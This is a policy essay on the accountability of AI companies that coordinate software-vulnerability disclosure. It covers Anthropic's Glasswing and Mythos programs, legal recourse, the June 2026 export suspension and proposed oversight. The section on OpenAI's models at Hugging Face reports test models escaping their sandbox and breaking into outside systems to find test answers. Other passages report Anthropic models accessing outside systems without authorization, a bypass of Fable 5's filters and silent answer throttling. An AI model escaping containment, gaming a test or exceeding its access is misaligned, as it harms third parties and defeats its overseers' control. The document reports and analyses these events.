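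Suppose all three methods would select Lakeside. Hillside would still have reason to care which one was used. It could demand an explanation from the ministry, and it would know that the lottery had given it an equal chance, but under rules like Anthropic's it could only ask the company again. Anyone who judges legitimacy only by results should not care about this difference, because the patients would be equally safe in each case.

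The company has a good claim to reject a network that cannot keep the model secure, because that is a technical judgment about its own product. It has a much weaker claim to decide whose patients matter more. A ministry that gives its reasons is better placed to make that choice. If the two networks had equally strong cases, a lottery would be fairer than letting the company choose.

If Hillside is in another country, the ministry loses much of this advantage, because it answers to Lakeside's voters, not to Hillside's. European organizations were in Hillside's position in June, when the US Commerce Department decided which partners could use Mythos 5.

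## To whom the coordinating companies answer

A waterworks supplier that Anthropic turns away can ask for an explanation and may get a helpful one, but accountability requires more. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Mark Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can question the explanation and pass judgment on it, and the actor may then face consequences.

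The forum that holds an actor to account can be a court, a parliament or a single journalist. Consequences range from a fine to bad publicity, and someone other than the forum may impose them, as when an audit office exposes waste and leaves parliament to act. But consequences must be possible, or the actor is only volunteering information. Publishing information is not enough, because nobody in particular has to examine it. Consulting hospitals before writing admission rules isn't enough either, because accountability concerns what the actor has already done.

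In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, shown by organizations that behave well, from accountability as a mechanism through which a forum can hold them to account. Anthropic's public dashboard of open-source flaws shows some of the virtue, but the mechanism depends on who can make the company answer for its conduct.

### Who could hold them to account

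Program members have a contract with Anthropic or OpenAI. They can see their own findings and whatever the company shares with them, and they can complain or leave. But the contract mostly makes them answer to the company. Anthropic can question what it finds in their usage data and cut them off. That is close to Bovens's full mechanism, with Anthropic as the forum. Members have much less power in return. When the US export order led Anthropic to switch off its newest models in June, businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*

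Anthropic became more answerable to shareholders when it went public on November 19, 2026, as the Associated Press reported. US securities law requires listed companies to publish audited accounts and describe their main risks. They must also disclose a cybersecurity incident, usually within four business days of deciding that it would matter to investors. Shareholders can vote, sell their shares, or sue over misleading statements. But because these rules protect investors, an incident that endangered a few waterworks without affecting Anthropic's value might not need to be disclosed, and a rejected application almost certainly wouldn't.

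Shareholders may even want the company to help outsiders less. Ferren, in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, warned before the listing that a public company's duties to its investors could make it less able to pay for other organizations' security. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, however, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors strike that balance, so an outside organization such as a hospital cannot.

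California has some of the most specific powers of any regulator. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Developers must usually do this every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

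Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control over a model count only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, which an analysis by the California State Assembly describes as a risk that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

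California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The guide *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that incident reports to the state are exempt from public-records requests and that the state instead writes an anonymized annual summary. New York and Illinois have passed laws on the same subjects, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law deals with dangerous models, so it gives no appeal to a hospital that a company turns away and doesn't limit how long Anthropic may withhold information about a flaw in someone else's software.

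Legislatures can summon executives, demand documents and change the law. They can also apply pressure informally, as Gottheimer did in May over Glasswing's confidentiality terms. But they need to know roughly what happened before they can ask for the right records.

Other governments can set conditions for companies that sell in their markets. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from developers of the most capable general-purpose models and, since August 2026, fine them, but the Commission cannot order Anthropic to admit a Greek hospital to its program. Woodward and Rogoyski describe access to frontier models as a privilege that the country producing them can withdraw within days, which gives dependent governments a reason not to press the companies too hard.

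The public sees what the companies publish and what journalists find out. It can embarrass a company and drive away customers, but it cannot force the company to hand over documents. Bovens doubts that public reporting and citizens' panels always amount to full accountability, because they often lack the power to judge or punish.

### Why outsiders have little legal recourse

Suppose Anthropic refuses to serve a company that makes control panels for waterworks. US law generally lets a private business choose its customers. Civil rights law forbids some grounds for refusal, such as race, and antitrust law occasionally makes a monopolist deal with a competitor, but neither is likely to help this manufacturer. If a federal agency had refused it a benefit, the manufacturer could usually ask a court whether the agency had followed the law and given adequate reasons, but it has no such claim against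 Anthropic.

If somebody leaked details of an unrepaired flaw from a coordinator's files and criminals used them to shut down a waterworks, the waterworks could win a negligence suit only by proving that the coordinator owed it a duty of care, broke that duty and caused the damage. US courts often reject claims for purely financial losses when the two sides have no contract. The waterworks would also need to show that the criminals learned of the flaw from the leak rather than finding it with their own AI model, and most of the evidence would be in the coordinator's files.

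A claim over late disclosure is even harder to win. US law rarely requires anyone to warn strangers about a danger they didn't create, such as a flaw in another company's product. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expressly creates no duty to warn. A court might find a duty if a coordinator had promised to warn a waterworks and the waterworks had relied on that promise, which gives coordinators a reason to promise as little as possible.

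European law offers a little more recourse, mostly against the software's maker. New EU product liability rules, which cover products sold after December 9, 2026, let people seek compensation when defective software injures them or damages their property. Companies cannot claim under them, so the waterworks would again need another basis for its case.

### Unauthorized users of Claude Mythos

A small group outside the program gained access to Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. The Next Web cites an April 21 Bloomberg report that the group met in a private online channel devoted to unreleased AI models and had used Mythos regularly since then. The group proved this to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting that one member was a contractor for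 Anthropic and that the group had not used the model for attacks.

The public heard about the breach from journalists, two weeks after it began. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a supplier's systems. This wording suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic had not noticed the intruders itself. The company was also investigating its own security. SB 53 probably didn't require Anthropic to tell California about the breach, because the intruders apparently used the model without taking its weights and nobody was hurt. The securities rules for listed companies did not yet apply to Anthropic.

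David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, and that this made a leak nearly inevitable. When a contractor, a supplier and Anthropic all contribute to a failure, outsiders struggle to work out who should answer for it, which Bovens calls the "problem of many hands". One solution is to hold the organization responsible as a whole. Here that would be Anthropic, since it chose the supplier and wrote the access rules.

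The breach did have consequences. News of unauthorized access reportedly helped persuade the White House to restrict Anthropic's models in June. But no forum had first made Anthropic explain the breach in public and judged its explanation. The restrictions also cut off many users who had done nothing wrong, including the EU agency ENISA.

### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their safeguards and believed it had isolated them from the internet. The models escaped and broke into computers running the live service of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI concluded that they were looking for the answers to the test.

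Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. It informed law enforcement, hired forensic specialists and told the public on July 16, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI (2026) says its security team had also noticed unusual activity, but the company did not announce its role until July 21. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face had shut down the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own test.

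The incident also showed how much a victim can depend on the companies' access rules. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the attack records, so it used GLM-5.2, the downloadable Chinese model, instead. OpenAI, whose models had caused the break-in, also decided when Hugging Face could use its less restricted models, and later gave it access through the Trusted Access program.

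OpenAI investigated the attack with the security firm CrowdStrike, under the oversight of its own Safety and Security Committee. It also invited the research organizations METR and Redwood Research to examine the models' behavior. The two organizations' report, published in late August, described about 700 AI agents taking part in the attack. But Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI limited the review to 18 days from June 26, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The reviewers also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of its security failures or the quality of its response, so they could not determine whether managers had ignored warnings.

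That omission matters because people made the decisions that led to the attack, and only a person or a company can answer for them. Woodward and Rogoyski object to saying the models had "gone rogue" because it draws attention away from the choice to disable safeguards and the failure to isolate the test.

Officials learned of the incident but had little power to follow up. At a state hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's emergency services office said that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. According to KQED, the law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. That bill would also have required yearly outside audits. OpenAI's leaders opposed it but have since called for a stronger SB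 53.

California's attorney general announced an investigation, and Congress began asking questions in September. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, demanded internal communications by October 1 and complained that the outside reviewers had seen too little. He also asked who is liable when an AI system attacks someone. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. OpenAI responded to both inquiries by pointing to the report it had already published. It does not have to hand over more in response to a senator's letter, though a subpoena could force it to.

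Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the attack in July because the investigation was continuing.

Anthropic then searched records of its own tests and announced on July 30 that its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems in three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, from January, which the first search had missed. The company found it in August while gathering records for an outside review by METR, and then searched about 481 million more records without finding another of similar severity. Anthropic told everyone affected, though apparently no law had required it to search its records.

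*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 leaders and experts ranked better incident sharing as the second most important need in AI security and methods for auditing AI companies as the seventh. Three of the paper's authors work for a firm that sells such audits and helped design the study, so they have an interest in the result. The limits on METR and Redwood's review still show why an audit needs terms that the audited company doesn't set.

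### Microsoft's early warnings to security vendors

The same problem existed before AI companies took on this role. Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has given security vendors details of flaws in Microsoft's products shortly before the company releases the patches, so that vendors can prepare protection for their customers in time. Members agree to keep the details secret.

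On July 8, 2025, Microsoft patched serious flaws in SharePoint, software that many organizations run on their own servers to share documents. Attackers had started using the flaws the day before. The patches were incomplete, and the security firm Eye Security eventually counted more than 400 victims, including the agency responsible for the US nuclear weapons stockpile. Microsoft attributed attacks to groups based in China.

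Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative suspected a leak, noting that Microsoft had briefed MAPP members on June 24, July 3 and July 7. Bloomberg reported later in July that Microsoft was investigating a possible leak. The timing suggests that a member leaked the details but doesn't prove it. A researcher had demonstrated the attack at a hacking contest in May, and others could have found the flaws independently.

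In August, Microsoft stopped giving sample attack code to program members in countries that make companies report flaws to the government, including China. Those members would get a written description only when the patch came out. Microsoft declined to discuss the state of its inquiry. It could punish members that broke its rules, and had expelled a Chinese member in 2012 for leaking information. But the 400 victims could not make Microsoft reveal who had received the details, or explain why it had waited almost four years after China's reporting rule took effect to change the program.

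### What Glasswing promised to report

Anthropic promised a 90-day report on Glasswing, due by July 6, 2026. The company's first update, on day 45, gave detailed totals for flaws in open-source software. Anthropic also advised software makers to release patches faster. It named a repaired flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, and promised a full technical analysis of the flaw within weeks.

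In the update, Anthropic kept its promise better for open-source code than for the partners' own products. It gave some individual results, such as a partner bank using Mythos to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, but not the total number of flaws that partners had fixed. Anthropic chose these examples itself, and companies tend to choose favorable ones. The update also didn't mention the unauthorized access that Bloomberg had reported a month earlier, although Anthropic had surely learned something about how well it had kept the model restricted.

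Anthropic promised "much more detail" once users had widely installed the patches, but set no date. It has continued to update its open-source dashboard, which lets outsiders check one part of the program. This voluntary reporting was valuable, but Anthropic chose the deadline, the measures and the examples, and nobody outside the company could require the missing figures or penalize it for leaving them out.

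### Who can replace a coordinator

Oversight of older coordinators has sometimes been weak. The CVE Board could not see the contract for its own program, and judges usually heard only Microsoft's side when it sought a takedown. But most older coordinators depend on money, permission or legal authority that someone else can withdraw. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on customers and investors, who may be satisfied with a program that serves outsiders badly. The US government can cut off access to a company's models, but the defenders who use them would lose access too.

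| Coordinator | Who appoints it | Who funds it | Who reviews it | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | The companies themselves | Customers and investors | Their own committees, reviewers they invite, and regulators for a few kinds of incident | Their own boards; the US government can suspend access to models |
| CERTs | Government sponsors, or national governments under EU law | Mostly governments | Sponsors, legislators and public auditors | Governments, by ending the funding or changing the law |
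| ISACs | Their industries; NERC for E-ISAC | Members' dues or industry charges, sometimes with public money | Boards, which members elect at FS-ISAC; NERC for E-ISAC | Members, by voting or leaving; NERC for E-ISAC |
| Government partnerships | Congress, the president or a public agency | Taxpayers, with staff and tools from companies | Legislators and public auditors | The government; companies can also withdraw |
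| Microsoft's takedowns | Microsoft, with a court's permission for each seizure | Microsoft | The judge in each case | A court can end a seizure, but only Microsoft can end its program |

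## Whether a company-run defense can last

A company's work as coordinator can end even if nobody tries to remove it from that role. A government can block the models the work depends on, or the company can withdraw them. The money for subsidized access can run out. Rivals and attackers can also catch up, and early access to one company's model is then worth little.

A waterworks that patched a flaw in May stays protected against it whatever happens to Anthropic. But programmers keep writing code with new flaws, and maintainers probably still have thousands of reported flaws to repair, so somebody has to keep finding and fixing them.

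### The June 2026 suspension

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had filters that blocked most cybersecurity requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, later found a way around Fable 5's filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

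The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required a license before any foreign national could use either model, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the department gave the company 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone and kept its older models available.

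*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports how David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, explained the government's reasons. According to Sacks, a trusted partner had demonstrated the bypass, and officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw Fable 5. He said that Anthropic refused and that the bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable, so the government turned to export controls as a last resort.

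In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the technique was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, known flaws. The company said it had received only verbal evidence, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

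If those tests are right, the Amazon report did not show that Fable 5 gave attackers anything new. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and officials had reason to worry that a narrow bypass might lead to a broader one. Politics may also have played a part. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly planned no similar controls on models with comparable abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who was already in a dispute with Anthropic, celebrated the order.

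The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied to every foreign person. The department had also advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a person who sends a prompt never sees the model's code or weights. The government could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

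Some defenders lost more than others. Dragos, like Cisco, kept the older Mythos Preview, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*. ENISA lost its access, and so did the NSA's red teams, which test systems by attacking them. According to an official cited by Defense One (2026), the red teams' authority to use Mythos had come through Glasswing. At companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software, work stopped partway through. Turner reports in *Cyber Leaders Warn Anthropic Ban Could Weaken Defenders* that more than 50 security professionals asked the government to lift the order. None of these accounts measures how many flaws defenders missed in the meantime.

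On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. These were about 100 US organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) puts Glasswing's membership at about 200 firms that month, which means many members were still waiting for access. OpenAI announced the same day that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. This gave officials a say in a second company's choice of customers without an export order.

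Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30 because, according to Lutnick's letter, Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks" (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops harmless coding requests more often. It promised to give officials earlier access to important new models, tell them quickly about serious bypasses, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and take part in the government's vulnerability clearinghouse.

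Anthropic called these steps a collaboration, but it was in a weak position to refuse. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the threat of another shutdown could have spoiled the company's plans to sell shares. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the 18-day interruption on the lack of proportionate remedies and of a standard process for judging such risks.

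### The Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation

Anthropic was already in court with another part of the government. The Pentagon had wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that, according to MeriTalk, bars defense contractors from using its models on Pentagon contracts.

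The Pentagon made two designations under different laws, which is why Anthropic has both won and lost. A California court blocked one in March and ruled against it again in August, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. An appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused in April to pause the other, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a conflict. It upheld that designation on September 25 by two votes to one. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

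The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Any company that runs its models on its own servers has the same ability, and Anthropic relies on it to block misuse. The government could therefore make the same argument against OpenAI or Google after a quarrel with them.

Officials still wanted Anthropic's cyber model, Mythos. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the NSA was using it despite the blacklist, and analysts told Breaking Defense (2026) that the Pentagon had exempted Mythos from its ban on most Anthropic products. Being useful to the military gave Anthropic only a little protection, since the Commerce Department's June order cut off the NSA anyway.

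### Access as part of national defense

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from the June suspension that access to frontier models is becoming part of a country's defenses, as attackers and defenders both use them more, and that Washington can revoke that access. If it does, attackers may keep similar abilities through stolen accounts or downloadable models, so a country could face AI-assisted attacks just after its own defenders lose their best tools.

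Most countries cannot solve this problem by building their own frontier model. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind such models, and the cost of training one has multiplied by 2.4 to 3.5 each year. Woodward and Rogoyski instead recommend that important organizations use at least two suppliers, keep a downloadable model on computers in their own country, and practice switching to it, so that a shutdown would weaken their defenses without removing them. They estimate that the computing for a national fallback would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

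They also want governments to negotiate for continued access, as they do for energy supplies. An agreement could include published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exceptions for allies and remedies for broken promises. They cite GPS as a warning to Washington. The United States kept the power to deny GPS to others in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

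Woodward and Rogoyski answer several objections. They argue that a country locked out for months suffers in the meantime, even though export controls on software tend to leak, as US limits on encryption did in the 1990s. They think it would be imprudent to plan on AI progress leveling off, though it might. They also argue that June may not have been a one-time mistake, because governments tend to reuse powers once they have tried them. OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 supports that last answer.

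Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, cautions against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe, since it may have reflected a real security concern. That is a fair point about motive, but ENISA lost its access either way. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves raise a stronger reason for caution. Most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and they think a poor country almost certainly gains more protection from spending money on fixing those than on training models. A NATO member would also find it hard to follow their advice to use suppliers from different producing countries, because the main alternative to an American service is a Chinese one. For such a country, running a downloaded model itself is the more realistic fallback.

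### When the company decides

Ukraine's experience shows how much can depend on one company's choices. SpaceX's Starlink satellites have connected Ukrainian soldiers, hospitals and officials to the internet since the first days of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. The first terminals arrived within days of a Ukrainian minister's public request, much faster than governments usually buy equipment.

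Later that year Ukraine asked SpaceX to turn on Starlink coverage near Russian-occupied Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Elon Musk, who controls the company, refused, and later said agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. In October 2022 he said SpaceX could not pay for the service indefinitely, then reversed himself within days. The Pentagon announced a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine in June 2023. The contract made the funding more secure, but SpaceX still owned the satellites.

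Anthropic and OpenAI have a similar power over approved defenders, though losing a model usually does harm more slowly than losing a satellite link. A control-panel manufacturer that loses Mythos keeps the patches it has already made. But a hospital under attack might suffer immediately if it relied on the model to analyze what the intruders were doing.

A company can also weaken its service without telling anyone. Ferren notes that Anthropic apologized on June 11 because Fable 5 had been silently limiting its answers to users suspected of trying to copy the company's technology. A company has good reason to prevent copying, but a defender who gets a weakened answer may conclude that the code they are checking is safe. Ferren argues that allies will not adopt models that their developers can throttle in this way.

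### What a scan costs when the credits end

Suppose the control-panel manufacturer scans one product with Mythos Preview, which reads 10 million tokens of code and notes and writes 1 million tokens of analysis. At the launch prices of $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, the scan costs $375. Weekly scans would cost $19,500 a year for one product and $780,000 for 40. Anthropic has since replaced Mythos Preview, so a buyer today would have to recalculate using the current model's prices.

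Checking a scan's results can cost far more than the scan itself. If a $375 scan reports 20 possible flaws, and an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends three hours on each, the company pays $6,000 for the checking, or 16 times the price of the scan. Credits for using a model cover only the scan. A large software company can afford both, but a small supplier might stop scanning when its credits run out, or keep scanning and leave the results unread.

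OpenAI promised its subsidy for only six months, and Anthropic now has public shareholders to satisfy. Ferren wants the US government to provide targeted funding when the cost of access conflicts with profits, and to support testing of widely used open-source projects and industrial control systems. Such support would protect defenders from a change in one company's budget, though the CVE program's trouble in 2025 shows that public funding can be unreliable too.

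Woodward and Rogoyski also worry that the AI companies are financially fragile, because they depend on investors' confidence to fund their enormous spending. Since they wrote, Anthropic has raised about $81 billion by selling shares, according to the Associated Press, so it is unlikely to run out of money soon. It could more easily decide to spend less on other people's security. If another company bought a failing AI developer, the models would probably survive, but the buyer might not continue the free access.

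### Whether open models end the gatekeeper's power

A company can ration access only while others lack a comparable model. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. British and American government testers compared its hacking skills with those of the best closed models, which only their developers can run. The table uses the results Woodward and Rogoyski report.

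| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Flaws in a browser engine, out of 41, that the model exploited to run any code it chose | 0 | 20 on average |

The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards. The gap is smaller for ordinary customers because the companies often block their requests. For simple flaws, there may be hardly any gap. Anthropic defended itself in June by arguing that much weaker models could find what Fable 5 had found. If so, defenders don't need Mythos to find such flaws. For the hardest work, the companies keep their power as long as they release better models before others catch up.

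Open models also create new dependencies. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized AI chips to run Kimi K3, so a hospital would have to rent it from a cloud provider. If that provider refused, the hospital could turn to another that hosts the same model. Criminals can also switch providers, and nobody can cut them off once they have their own copy of the model.

Governments might restrict open models too. When reports in July suggested that the United States might limit access to Chinese open models, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Woodward and Rogoyski write that OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. Both companies would gain customers from such a limit, whatever its security benefits. In October China proposed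 its own export controls on 23 AI technologies but exempted technology already released as open source, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). An organization that wants a dependable fallback should therefore store its own copy of the weights.

If good models spread, Anthropic will have less control over who can search for flaws and who can be cut off. It will still hold its list of unrepaired flaws and decide how quickly to report them. Maintainers will hear from more people about the same flaws, which will make coordination more necessary.

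### Who could take over

The Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites on June 25. It is the closest thing in open-source software to the independent public-private body that Anthropic suggested in April. Its 19 founding members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and Vodafone. They have agreed to support a shared response team and a single disclosure process. If an important project has no active maintainer, Akrites will maintain it as a last resort.

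Infosecurity Magazine compares Akrites with four other efforts that companies announced between May and July.

| Effort | Led by | Main work | Who benefits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | Repairing the older software versions that large companies still run | Its customers |
| Athena | Chainguard | Pooling members' findings and building repaired versions | Members, before public disclosure |
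| Akrites | Linux Foundation | Checking reports and sending them to maintainers with patches | Everyone who uses the repaired project |
| OSERA | Moderne, with a finance industry foundation | Sharing the cost of repairing old versions | Member banks |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Nvidia at first | Developing open security tools for AI systems | Organizations that build or run AI agents |

The Open Secure AI Alliance moved under the Linux Foundation's governance on September 2, as THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* reports. The alliance is also drafting a way for AI developers to confidentially share lessons from incidents and near misses.

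Akrites could relieve maintainers of much of the work that Anthropic's reports have created. Anyone who wants its help must submit a patch along with the report of a flaw. The response team then tests both, merges duplicates and follows each project's policy on secrecy. Christopher Robinson, its chief technology officer, said Akrites had received thousands of reports within two months, about 30 percent of them duplicates. He expected the platform, which is based on CERT/CC's VINCE, to begin taking automated reports in September and eventually to produce dozens to hundreds of patches a day.

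Those are plans. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck told Infosecurity Magazine that announcing such a project is much easier than coordinating disclosure on a large scale, and he wants to see public evidence of disclosures. Akrites also depends on its members, who pay fees and each lend between one and ten engineers. The work could continue if one member left, but many might lose interest at the same time. Robinson recalled that after earlier famous flaws "everyone got scared, got together and fixed things" and then moved on.

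The members' money also gives them influence. Akrites ranks reports partly by lists that members define, so a library used by large banks may get attention before one used mainly by small waterworks. The group says it will coordinate with governments, but none of its founding members is a public agency, so it falls short of the mixed body Anthropic described.

Anthropic has not handed over its own role either. It joined Akrites in June but was still setting its own disclosure deadlines in November, and it still decides who gets Mythos. If Anthropic stopped its program tomorrow, Akrites could continue with the reports it already had. But Akrites would also need a list of the flaws Anthropic had found but not yet reported, and the launch announcement doesn't mention any duty for members to provide one.

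## What oversight the role should carry

Anthropic and OpenAI could keep running their programs and still answer to outsiders for particular decisions. The right check depends on the decision. A hospital that an AI company turns away needs a way to appeal, while a software maker needs to know that the company's files on unrepaired flaws in its products are secure.

### A safeguard for each decision

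A company should publish its admission criteria, give each rejected applicant a reason, and let an outside panel hear appeals. Anthropic already publishes criteria, so the panel is the main thing missing. The company can judge better than a panel whether an applicant would keep a model secure, so on that question the panel should only be able to ask it to reconsider. But if the company refused a rural hospital because it ranked other applicants higher, the panel should be able to overrule it. Appeals would cost little. If a company refused 2,000 applicants a year, 5 percent appealed, and each case cost $3,000, the panel would cost $300,000 a year. Detailed criteria help dishonest applicants prepare, so the company should keep secret how it catches them.

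A public record should list the software a company has searched, the date of each search, and the rule the company used to choose what to search. It might show fifty scans of browser code and none of the software that controls waterworks. But naming a project before its maintainers have fixed it tells attackers where to look. The company could show an outside reviewer the full list immediately and publish each entry after the disclosure deadline, so the public would learn of a neglected industry some months late. The record would also be easier to judge against an up-to-date public plan. Senator Warner's office (2026) complains that some US infrastructure sectors have cybersecurity plans more than a decade old, and has proposed a bill that would make CISA update all 16 within nine months.

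A company that holds information about flaws in other people's systems should encrypt it, log who opens each file, and use it only to get the flaws fixed. That last rule would bar the company from passing the information to an intelligence agency for spying. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* similarly recommends that the US government keep none of the flaws it discovers while reviewing new models, because Chinese models might find the same ones within months. Intelligence agencies would lose some ways into foreign systems, and defenders would have fewer people who could see a flaw and help with it. An inspector should examine the files at the company, because a copy kept elsewhere would give thieves another target.

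Someone outside the company should also check that it meets its disclosure deadlines, counted from the day it confirms a flaw. Anthropic's deadlines start only when it reports one. The company could send the checker a dated hash of each confirmed finding, much as Anthropic published hashes in April, so the checker could later verify the date without storing the details. Overloaded maintainers should be able to pause the deadline, even though this would leave their users exposed for longer.

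The checker should look at who received the warning as well as when. Johnson (2026) reports in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* that OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal of Australia's social services agency in June and that OpenAI learned of it in August. According to Australia's prime minister, the company notified the government on September 10 by writing to a general inbox.

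Before a company withdraws access, it should give the user a reason, 30 days' notice and a chance to reply. A suspected attacker would use those 30 days to attack, so the company needs the power to suspend such a user at once, and an outside reviewer should check the evidence within three days. Some dishonest users will still exploit the notice period. Officials should have to follow the same rule, since they gave Anthropic only 90 minutes' notice in June.

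### Self-regulation with a regulator behind it

The AI companies could adopt these safeguards through an industry body. Free Systems' *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, by an adviser who helped design Meta's Oversight Board, suggests that such bodies are more credible when independent experts assess the members, companies that stay out are at a disadvantage, most of the industry takes part, and a regulator, insurer or court gives weight to the body's judgments.

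US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. All of them joined, because a meltdown at one plant would have turned the public against all the others. INPO sends experienced operators to inspect and grade each plant. The heads of the other utilities learn the grades, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance costs.

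The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission could also close a plant. In 1987 it shut Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO had criticized the plant's management for years with little effect, but after the shutdown its criticism helped force out the owner's top executives. Free Systems credits INPO with a marked improvement in safety and notes that the American nuclear industry then stagnated for decades. Federal rules became stricter in the same years, so INPO wasn't solely responsible for either outcome.

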